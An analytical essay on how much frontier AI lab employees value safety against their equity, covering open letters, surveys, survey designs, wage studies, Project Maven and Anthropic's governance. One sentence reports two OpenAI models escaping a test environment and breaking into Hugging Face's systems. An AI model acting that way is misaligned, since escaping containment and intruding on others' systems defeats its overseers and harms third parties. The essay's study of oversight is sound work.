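In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) had called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". Such a ban would cost a lab much more than the military limits because it would rule out the lab's main goal. Several labs have said that they are trying to build superintelligence, and part of their value rests on the hope that they will succeed.

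The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which collected almost 65,000 signatures in its first weeks. Hardly any came from frontier labs. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, with no senior leaders among them. It lists nobody at Meta or xAI, although the institute's newsletter mentions signers from Meta, who may have been former employees. The institute counted only people it could identify as current staff, so the list may omit employees who signed without naming their employer.

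One chief executive, Peng Zhang of the Chinese lab z.AI, did sign. His signature is more surprising than an engineer's because he was asking governments to ban something his own company might otherwise sell. But he didn't risk displeasing a boss, and a ban that also bound richer American rivals might have suited his smaller company.

No government has adopted the ban. Nine months after the call for a ban, lab staff signed a softer statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in large numbers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signers were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

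OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement, and Dario Amodei signed it himself, so it does not belong among letters that go against the employer. It is useful for comparison with the call for a ban because many of the same people could have signed both. A copy of the first day's signature list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The total of 1,054 is about 70 times the 15 who had backed a ban.

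Events explain some of the difference. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This may have made staff much more worried. The wording also mattered. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the July statement the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and opposed stopping AI development altogether. McCoy would presumably have refused to sign the October statement no matter how frightening the technology looked.

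Even people who signed the same text disagreed. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order "to survive". Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee, then resigned six weeks later and suggested a temporary ban. The list did not distinguish him from the hundreds of colleagues who stayed. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI could well destroy humanity, accused the drafters of "softpedaling". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that they had been ambiguous on purpose, but thought this was an acceptable tradeoff for so many signatures.

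### From signatures to rates

The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the July signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The table divides the earlier letters' signatures by the same headcounts (5,567 for Anthropic, 10,473 for OpenAI and 10,219 for Google DeepMind). The July row uses Trask's signature counts, which are slightly later than akrolsmir's.

| Letter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, including DeepMind |
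|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | 6 (0.1%) | 4 (0.04%) | 5 (0.05%) |
| Limits on military use, early 2026 | Staff not asked | 93 (0.9%) | 573 (5.6%) |
| Tools for pacing AI, July 2026 | 546 (9.8%) | 350 (3.3%) | 199 (1.9%) |

The headcounts are a weak point. OpenAI was much smaller when its staff signed the earlier letters. Its 2025 average of about 4,000 employees would give signing rates of 0.1% for the ban and 2.3% for the military letter. LinkedIn headcounts also depend on people updating their profiles.

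Google's rates are even less certain because people outside DeepMind signed too. The July list, for instance, includes a security officer from Google's cloud business. Google's parent company has more than 180,000 employees, so 573 signers would be only 0.3% of them. The choice of denominator therefore changes the rate for the military letter by a factor of about 18.

A signature rate of 1% or 2%, even if exact, doesn't show what share of staff care. Suppose that 2,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI. If half of them see a letter about it in time, 1,000 could sign. If 40% of those accept the wording, 400 are left, and if a quarter of those are willing to risk their manager's displeasure, 100 sign. The signature rate is then 2%, although 40% of staff are worried. A lab where only 4% are worried would have the same rate if half of the worried staff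 signed.

In general, the rate *r* is the product of four fractions:

*r* = *c* × *s* × *w* × *f*

Here *c* is the share of staff who are concerned, *s* is the share of concerned staff who see the text, *w* is the share of those who accept its wording, and *f* is the share of those willing to sign despite the risk. To find *c*, an observer has to divide *r* by *s*, *w* and *f*, which nobody has measured for any of these letters.

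Thezvi thought the July organisers had concentrated on senior people, so *s* was probably lower among junior staff. The jump from 15 signers to more than 1,000 suggests *w* can be tiny for a strongly worded demand. As for *f*, 267 of the first 1,134 July signers (24%) stayed anonymous even though some of their bosses had signed. They may have feared strangers online more than their managers. About half of the military letter's signers hid their names at one stage, which suggests that opposing the government, and perhaps an employer, made people more cautious. Both figures leave out anyone too nervous to trust the organisers with their identity.

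The formula also assumes that everyone who signs is concerned. That is reasonable when signing is risky, but less so when the chief executive has signed first and employees can please their employer by signing too. Anthropic's 9.8% could therefore include some people who cared little about the subject, while the six who backed the ban were almost certainly sincere.

### Military use and loss of control

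At Google, 573 people signed the military letter and 199 signed the July statement, while at OpenAI 93 signed the military letter and 350 signed the July statement. If both letters measured the same concern for safety, it would be hard to say which company's staff had more of it.

The two letters were about different dangers. People who object to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons mainly fear what those in power will do with an AI system that works as intended, while people who fear loss of control think the system may act against everyone's intentions, including its builders'. A civil libertarian might therefore sign the military letter but consider superintelligence a fantasy, and an engineer who expects AI to escape human control within five years might still be willing to work for the armed forces.

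The remedies also put different amounts of money at risk. A lab can address concerns about military use by declining some contracts or changing their terms. Reducing the danger of losing control of AI might require the lab to delay its best models, and that delay could cost far more. Signing the military letter is therefore weak evidence that an employee would accept a pause in development.

Autonomous weapons belong partly to both debates, since a person may want human oversight of a weapon because the AI could malfunction. Google staff have also protested against military work since 2018, which may have made them easier to mobilise. The leaders' positions differed too, since OpenAI endorsed the July statement but made its own deal with the Pentagon. Comparing the two lists would show how many people publicly signed both, but it would miss the many anonymous signers.

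### The letter after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council. They urged the company to keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors. They also asked it to set clear rules for working with such groups and to protect open disagreement among staff.

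They also argued that labs should not adopt designs that make models harder to monitor. Researchers can currently learn a good deal from the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If a less readable design turned out to be more capable, a lab that followed this advice could lose money by forgoing it while competitors went ahead. This is why the three also supported coordination across the industry.

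All three gave their names, but OpenAI had already fired them, so they could no longer lose their jobs by signing. No current employee signed with them, but this is poor evidence of what colleagues thought, because the three wrote as the people dismissed and did not present the letter as a petition. If the firings made colleagues afraid to speak, as the three believe, a low signature rate on the next letter at OpenAI would be even harder to interpret, but each public signature would be better evidence of conviction.

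Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, at the end of the month, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

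Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI staff had already gone beyond signing letters and given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance. This is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors. It backs candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier labs, and its founders created it partly to counter a network supported by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

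The seven gave an average of about $31,000 each. If one of them thought the gift had a 0.1% chance of bringing about a safety rule, the decision rule implies that they valued the safety rule at more than $31 million, before counting any risk to their career. Still, the average gift was only about 2% of the $1.5 million in equity that OpenAI granted its average employee in 2025. Many colleagues could have afforded to give as much, but some were foreign citizens without permanent residence, whom American law bars from giving to political campaigns.

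## What surveys have asked lab staff, and how a better one would work

Letters and donations are evidence mainly about the people who signed or gave. In a survey, researchers can ask all of a lab's staff the same question, including those who would never sign anything. No survey asking frontier lab staff to weigh safety against their equity appears to have been published or leaked. Existing surveys cover how hard it is to speak up, how fast AI will progress, and how employees use AI in their work.

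### A survey about speaking up

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, opened an anonymous survey to anyone working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The main part takes about five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from raising them, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for disclosing them.

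AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. They will probably be more useful for identifying obstacles to speaking up than for measuring priorities, because how free employees feel to speak doesn't show whether they put safety ahead of their shares.

An anonymous survey of lab staff also has to keep out people who don't work at a lab. AIWI recruits in ways that give it a first indication of where respondents work, and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form and removes contradictory answers afterwards. This should stop most pranksters, but a recent former employee could probably get through.

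These checks make the promise of anonymity less clear. AIWI tells staff it collects no metadata, meaning information about how and when someone filled in the form, but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion. Both could be true if, for example, the software records how long each page took but nothing about the device, though an employee with $5 million in unvested shares may not want to rely on that.

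AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies, so respondents gain nothing by making their employer look good. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders won't learn from the report whether staff find it harder to raise concerns at one lab than at another.

### What Anthropic has asked its own staff

Anthropic polled its employees in August 2026 and asked American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

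A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the two polls. Anthropic received answers from 1,334 employees across all departments in four days, and did not weight them to match the workforce. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. If 15% of the public had no view on Nobel-level discoveries, the 39% would be about 33% of everyone asked.

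The 91% figure for staff is more uncertain. Nolan put Anthropic's headcount at more than 5,000 in November. If it was 5,000 in August, about 27% of staff responded. If all of them answered this question, roughly 1,214 people expected a Nobel-level discovery. The share of all staff who expected one could then be anywhere from 24%, if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, and the true figure is probably high, but the poll doesn't establish that it is 91%.

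Even an exact figure would measure what employees believe about AI, and wouldn't show whether they put safety ahead of their shares. An employee who expects extraordinary AI by 2030 has reason to think that safety matters more, which raises *a*, the value of the safety gain in the decision rule. When Sacher and colleagues put the responses into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median member of the public. Someone who expects that much growth also has reason to expect their shares to rise, which raises the personal cost, *C*, if acting means forfeiting unvested shares.

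An earlier internal survey at Anthropic was not anonymous. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 engineers and researchers how they used Claude, and the first item on its *Claude at Work Survey* was the respondent's name. The other items covered experience, tasks and productivity, but not safety priorities or pay. Some respondents still said uncomfortable things, including one who expected AI eventually to "do everything and make me and many others irrelevant", but it is harder to tell a named colleague that you would oppose a safety measure to protect your shares.

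### Researchers outside the labs

A large survey of AI researchers gives a very different impression of the field's worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers with papers on the preprint server arXiv to take part in June and July 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use and misuse each came up in roughly 10% of answers. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

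Of the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23%, about 980 people, worked in industry or the public sector around the world, and very few of them can have worked at a frontier lab. The answers also predate most of the progress that alarmed lab staff in 2026.

Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately from existential risk. The question's wording also matters, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might still name disinformation as their biggest worry, since it is already happening. An earlier survey asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that question for hiding uncertainty and excluding other ideas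 of risk. Their own open question allows for those ideas, but the answers don't show how worried people are about anything except their first choice.

One result is more relevant to whether staff would contradict their employer. Among researchers in industry, 43% said AI companies should train models on text or images only with the creator's explicit permission, which would make training data harder to get. The figure among academics was 47%, and the difference was not significant. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. So working for a company seems to affect some opinions much more than others, though respondents give up nothing by supporting a strict rule in a questionnaire.

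### How a survey can mislead

Suppose again that 2,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI. Management surveys the staff, and 10% of the worried employees and 30% of the others answer. Of the 1,100 respondents, 200 are worried, or 18%. Later a whistleblowing group runs its own survey, and 20% of the worried employees answer but only 5% of the others. Now 400 of the 550 respondents are worried, or 73%. Both surveys miss the true figure of 40%, even though everyone who responded answered honestly.

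Published response rates can also overstate how many people completed a survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 in the final analysis were 4.3%. Anthropic got a higher rate in 2025 by messaging 207 people directly, of whom 31% responded. It got its other 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels, where the number of people who saw it and ignored it is unknown. A good way to find out how non-respondents differ is to pick perhaps 100 of them at random and keep sending them personal requests until most have answered.

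Some staff won't answer because they doubt the survey is really anonymous, and they may be right. Leaving out names does little to protect them if the form asks for team, office and start date, because a lab may have only one safety researcher in London who joined in March 2024. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a proposal for legislation, says anonymous surveys indicate that employees fear retaliation. Those surveys could easily understate the fear, since the most frightened people are the least likely to take part.

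A lab and an outside organisation could solve much of this together. The organisation would print one random code for each employee and seal the codes in identical envelopes, which the lab would shuffle and hand out without knowing who got which code. The organisation wouldn't know any names, but it could still be confident that each response came from an employee, that nobody had answered twice, and that its response rate was accurate. To keep people from being identified by their job details, it would publish no figures for groups of fewer than, say, 30 people.

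Answers that flatter the respondent are harder to deal with. Anthropic's staff all passed its culture interview, so they know the admirable answer to a question about safety and the stock price, and many may have rehearsed it. No record shows how much someone would sacrifice for safety, so there is nothing to compare their answers with. Anthropic acknowledged that its 2025 respondents, who were not anonymous, might have exaggerated how much Claude helped them, but it could compare their estimate of a 50% productivity gain with the 67% rise in completed code changes per engineer it had seen when it adopted its Claude Code tool.

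Employers also decide which questions to ask and which answers to release. On the day it published the expectations poll, Anthropic released *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, in which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that staff produced more code and closed more sales per person as AI agents spread through the company. They also reported a less flattering result, that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, which is a real problem for human oversight. But if a lab found that most of its staff would oppose a pause because they wanted to protect the value of their shares, it would have little reason to announce this shortly before selling stock to the public. A lab can address this by publishing the questionnaire before anyone answers it and giving an outside organisation the right to release every result.

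### The list experiment

Researchers use a list experiment when honest answers would embarrass people or get them into trouble. Respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. At a lab, one could work as follows.

1. The researchers divide 1,200 employees at random into two groups of 600.
2. One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I moved to another city for this job" and "I have a pet". Each person reports only the number that are true.
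3. The other group gets the same four statements and a fifth, sensitive one: "I would oppose a six-month safety pause if it halved the value of my shares."
4. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second's.

If the averages are 1.80 and 2.05, the difference of 0.25 means that an estimated 25% of staff would oppose the pause, because the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages when people are assigned to the groups at random. An employee who answered "three" has not revealed whether the sensitive statement was one of the three. The researchers could also ask another group directly whether they would oppose the pause. If only 8% of that group said yes, the 17-point gap would suggest how many staff hide their opposition when they have to answer openly.

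Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation unrelated to safety. If the numbers people report have a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups, the margin of error at the 95% level is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 36%. Asking all 1,200 people directly would give a margin of about 2.5 points if they told the truth. For a safety team of 200, divided into two groups of 100, the list experiment's margin grows to 28 points, which makes the result nearly useless.

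If all four harmless statements are true of someone in the second group, answering "five" reveals that the fifth statement is true of them too. The list should therefore include statements that are rarely true together, such as "I usually cycle to work" and "I usually drive to work". This also makes people's totals more alike, which could reduce the margin in the example to about eight points.

The method depends on people counting honestly. Someone who spots the sensitive statement among remarks about pets and bicycles may leave it out to be safe. The method can reduce bias in who responds only by making the survey feel less risky. It also cannot correct for employees who misjudge themselves. Someone who sincerely believes they would accept the pause will leave the statement out of the count, even if they would actually oppose the pause.

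### The choice experiment

A list experiment can estimate how many people would oppose one particular pause. Researchers can learn how much money staff would give up for a safety measure by asking them to choose between job offers.

Suppose the safety measure is an outside auditor who can delay a release. Researchers write job offers that vary at random in equity, salary, location, computing power and whether the lab has such an auditor. They show each employee about ten pairs of offers and ask which job they would take in each pair. Employees who always choose more equity don't have to admit that they care little about safety, because the researchers never ask them about it directly.

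With enough answers, the researchers can isolate the effect of having an auditor and the effect of paying more equity. The table gives invented results for pairs of labs that differ only in that one has an auditor and the other pays more equity.

| Extra equity per year at the lab without an auditor | Share of staff choosing the lab with an auditor |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| $250,000 | 62% |
| $500,000 | 50% |
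| $1 million | 27% |

The usual statistical model works with the odds of choosing a job. If *P* is the share who choose the lab with the auditor, and *e* is the other lab's extra equity in units of $100,000, then

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b* − *m* × *e*.

Here *b* measures the attraction of the auditor and *m* the attraction of each extra $100,000 in equity. With no extra equity, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so *b* is 1. With an extra $1 million, *e* is 10 and the logarithm of the odds is about −1. The logarithm has fallen by 2 over ten steps, so *m* is 0.2. Staff are evenly split when *e* equals *b*/*m*, which is 5, so in this example the auditor is worth $500,000 a year in equity to a typical employee.

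That price could be the average of very different views. Nearly everyone might value the auditor at around $500,000, or half the staff might give up hardly anything to have one while the rest would refuse almost any sum to go without. Including some pairs with a gap of $5 million would help distinguish these cases. The formula predicts that almost nobody would choose the lab with the auditor at that gap, so if 20% still did, a sizeable minority would value the auditor far more than the average suggests.

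Preferring to work at a careful lab is also different from being willing to pay for a safer world. The auditor in the example exists whether or not the employee takes the job. Someone might choose that lab because they want a clear conscience or expect fewer scandals there.

Researchers can get closer to the second question by asking staff how they would vote on a measure at their own lab. The employee in the earlier example would lose $3 million if a pause cut the share price by 30%. They lose the money only if the pause happens, so *p*, the chance that their vote decides the matter, applies to both the benefit, *a*, and the cost, *C*. If they vote for their real interests and values, they should support the pause when *p* × *a* > *p* × *C*. Since *p* cancels out, this means they should support it if they value the safety gain at more than $3 million. Researchers could show different employees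 price falls of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% to find how large a loss brings support below half.

A voter who is unlikely to decide the result also risks little by choosing the noble answer. Both the imaginary vote and the imaginary job offers let people be generous with money they will never have to give up. The lab could make some choices real by announcing that it will carry out one answer from each of 20 employees, drawn at random. It might let them exchange $50,000 of their next equity grant for extra outside testing of a model. The lab could only honour small sums, so researchers would still have to guess what employees would choose when millions were at stake.

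### What people in other jobs have paid for their principles

Economists have used real job offers to measure how much pay people in ordinary jobs give up for their principles. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) examined whether job-seeking biologists with doctorates accepted lower pay from companies that let them publish research. The best scientists tend to get offers with both high pay and freedom to publish, so Stern compared different offers made to the same person. Jobs that allowed publication paid roughly a quarter less.

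Stern's sample was small, but the comparison controls for much of the difference in talent. Part of the salary the scientists gave up may have been an investment rather than a sacrifice for principle, because publishing builds a reputation that can lead to a better job later. Safety work can build a reputation too, but an employee who publicly opposes a profitable release is more likely to damage their career.

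Vanessa Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran experiments on two online marketplaces where people bid for short jobs. She told some workers about the employer's social responsibility before they said how much pay they wanted. On Elance, which offered mainly skilled freelance work, these workers asked for about 12% less than the others. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which offers small tasks, they asked for about 44% less. Because she chose at random who saw the message, differences between the workers can't easily explain the result.

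Workers may have read the message as a sign that this employer would treat them well and pay on time, and even someone with no interest in good causes would accept lower pay for that. The amounts were also small, since a 12% reduction on a $50 job is $6. And a company's charitable giving doesn't conflict with doing the job, whereas a safety measure at a lab may delay the product the employee is building.

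Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber (2020) studied the opposite case in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*. Using surveys, labour market records and a laboratory experiment, they found that work people consider immoral pays more. In the laboratory, the people who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to end up doing such work.

Because a company can hire the workers who object least, the extra pay for work people find wrong can be far below what most would demand. For example, if 100 workers would each want a different amount, spread evenly from $1,000 to $100,000 a year, a company that needs only 20 of them can fill the jobs by paying each person it hires $20,000 extra. An economist who saw only wages might conclude that a clear conscience is worth $20,000, although the average worker would want about $50,000 and some would want about $100,000.

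### From ordinary wages to millions in shares

None of these three studies involved people with fortunes in their employer's stock, and it isn't obvious how to apply the results to people who have them. If people would give up a fixed percentage of their pay for a principle, Stern's 25% discount would come to $375,000 of the $1.5 million in equity that OpenAI granted its average employee in 2025. If they would give up a fixed sum, the same discount on a $100,000 salary would be $25,000, which is a fifteenth as much and less than 2% of the grant.

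Wealth could make staff either more or less willing to give up money for safety. Someone who already has $50 million can give up $375,000 a year without noticing, so rich staff may be more willing to accept lower pay at a careful lab. But a safety measure that halved the share price would cost the same person $25 million if all their money were in the company. People usually mind losing something they own more than being offered less of something they don't yet have. The scientists and the online workers accepted less money in advance, which may be easier than losing half a fortune.

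The work on immoral jobs is also harder to apply to labs because staff disagree about which choice is moral. An employee who thinks a careful lab must stay at the frontier will not demand extra pay for helping it stay there, and might accept less. Jacob Coxon came to believe the opposite while doing the same kind of work. High pay at a lab could therefore attract people who don't mind the risk, who think they are reducing it, or who have skills that every competitor wants, and researchers can't distinguish these groups by wages alone.

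Stern's method would apply to AI labs better than his numbers would. Strong AI researchers often have offers from several labs at once, with written terms for salary and equity. An outside group could collect these offers in confidence, record each lab's safety practices, and compare the offers that each person accepted and rejected. An advantage of this design is that researchers who chose a lower offer would really have given up the money. The study would need perhaps a few hundred researchers to separate the effect of safety practices from other differences between labs, such as their models, colleagues and share price prospects.

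## Whether staff can act as a check on their company

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated their board in four days to bring back their chief executive. No workforce is known to have used such power to stop a lab from training or releasing a model. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at an AI company "actually gets to say no" when commercial pressure and safety conflict.

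Staff can help check their company only if four conditions hold. They must know about the danger and care enough to accept a personal loss for acting on it. They must act together, because a lab can ignore or dismiss one person. They must also be hard to replace, or the lab can let them leave and carry on. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold about 24% of the time. The real odds are probably somewhat better, since colleagues who talk openly are more likely both to hear of a danger and to act on it together.

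### The case for relying on researchers

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that outsiders focus too much on chief executives and too little on the people who build the models, who are scarce. One AI technologist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but few people can extend what the best models do, and training more such people takes years. A lab that loses them may not recover, whereas an ordinary technology company could fill most of its jobs from thousands of candidates. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's 770 staff would cost roughly $25 billion, which is some evidence that executives share this view.

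The investor also thinks researchers are well placed to use this power, and calls them society's first and last line of defence. In the investor's view, they know which fixes would help and which would backfire, and they can change how a lab tests a model long before a legislature could pass a law about it. The investor adds that they hear more criticism than their leaders do and are less likely to defend past decisions out of pride.

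The investor also concedes that leaders control the budgets, that probably no single employee could stop a release, and that when people resign because they cannot change a company's direction, others with similar ideas take their place. The investor therefore wants staff to organise, and suggests that they elect a representative to the board or form a works council, a body of employees that management has to consult.

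The essay assumes that researchers have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the value of the company's stock "at all costs". This is less true now than when the essay was written, because many Anthropic employees have millions of dollars in shares, which gives them a strong incentive too. It still holds for a recent recruit compared with a founder.

### Why staff might not use their power

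In most strikes, workers ask for a larger share of what their company earns, but staff who protest for a costly safety measure have to recruit colleagues who would lose money if it were adopted. If a pause cut Anthropic's share price by 30% from the offer price, its employees would together lose about $70 billion, or an average of $13 million each.

Labs also choose whom they hire. The Brookings essay warns that some labs are tempted to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical. Anthropic's culture interview selects for people who say they care about safety, but it may also select for people who accept the company's view that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier. Such employees could sincerely fear AI and still vote against a pause, because they would expect a less careful company to take the lead.

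Secrecy can keep staff from learning enough to object. A lab has good reason to limit who sees its research, because spies and competitors want to steal it. But the same limits may mean that nobody who knows about an alarming test result also knows the release date. Employees who try to gather such information from colleagues run a risk. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. In November 2023, ordinary OpenAI staff could not read the memo that had persuaded the board to act.

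Even a successful protest binds only one lab. If its staff force a six-month delay and the nearest rival is three months behind, the rival reaches the same capability three months after the lab would have without the delay, so the world gains three months instead of six. If the rival is also less careful, the delay may not have been worth it. Anthropic's management takes a similar view of acting alone. Mowshowitz read the company's share registration as committing it to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow down only if the whole industry does.

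This objection is much weaker against demands that don't slow a lab down. Staff could insist on better monitoring, an outside auditor, or a clear rule about who may override a failed test, and a rival would gain little from any of these. Employees of several labs can also make the same demand at once, as they did in the letters of 2026, though they have not yet jointly threatened to stop work.

### Google and Project Maven

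Google's staff met all four conditions in 2018. The company had agreed the previous year to help the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google did not announce the contract, and many employees learned of it from internal discussions. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology.

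About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, just under 5% of the roughly 85,000 who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about a dozen employees resigned. Nine engineers also refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that separates sensitive computers from other networks. Google had to postpone the feature, which it needed to win more military work. Per person, the refusal probably put more pressure on Google than the letter did, because Google had asked these engineers to do the job.

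On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but allowed other work with armed forces. Staff had therefore ended the project but had not won the complete ban they asked for. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

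Google gave up little revenue when it gave way on Maven. The Intercept reported internal emails in which Google employees expected the contract to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2017, so employees did not have to worry about their shares. A frontier lab that delayed its best model would give up far more. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over work on the project, so the Pentagon did not have to give up anything.

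Google also retreated from the concession over time. In 2022 Google and three other companies won another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, less than seven years after Pichai had published them, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in the announcement that democracies should lead AI development. Google then signed the military agreement over which Alex Turner resigned in 2026, although 573 of its staff had signed that year's letter on military use.

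Since 2018, the dismissals had made protest riskier and competition in AI had made government contracts more attractive. And 573 people were far fewer than 4,000. Nobody can say how much each of these mattered. But because the 2018 pledges were company policy, Google could delete them once it worried less about how its staff would react.

### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic has given its staff a role that is harder to remove because it comes with a class of stock. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company said it would issue Class E shares to employees other than the seven co-founders. These shares carry no economic rights, so holders cannot profit from them, and they vote only on "certain limited matters". Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that holders who join a competitor lose their Class E shares.

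What staff can do with their shares depends on how Anthropic chooses its seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the arrangement, based on the final prospectus. A general shareholder vote elects three directors, and the founders control it through their special Class F share. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no say in that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors through a single Class T share, although one of those seats needs an extra approval.

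The Trust has five seats, and its trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly through the directors they pick.

The staff vote concerns the seat that needs extra approval. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the Trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Popular AI describes Class E more broadly, as voting on "specified protections".

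The difficulty of winning such a vote depends on how votes are counted. If each of about 5,300 employees had one vote and the decision needed a majority of all of them, about 2,650 would have to agree. The 546 who signed the July statement on pacing AI would be about a fifth of that majority, so people worried about safety would need many allies in sales, engineering and operations. A two-thirds requirement would raise the number to about 3,530. If employees instead had votes in proportion to their stock, the result might be decided by a few hundred early hires, who have the most money at stake.

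### Whether founders and staff can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the October version of the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. The vote on the designated director covers only one of seven seats, but that could be enough because the Trust's majority on the board is also a single seat. The table shows what happens if all the directors except the designated one split according to who elected them.

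| What staff do | Directors on the Trust's side | Directors on the founders' side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the Trust's nominee | 4 | 3 | The Trust's side wins |
| Reject the nominee, and the seat stays empty | 3 | 3 | A tie |
| Block the removal of a director who sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The founders' side wins |

The founders may need only a tied board vote to get their way. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company before its listing, says the chief executive breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, an empty seat would give Dario Amodei the deciding vote on most questions. A motion to dismiss him would presumably count as a conflict, but a tie would still leave him in office. An empty seat is quite possible. One of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since May when loops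 wrote in October, and it was still vacant when Anthropic filed to go public later that month.

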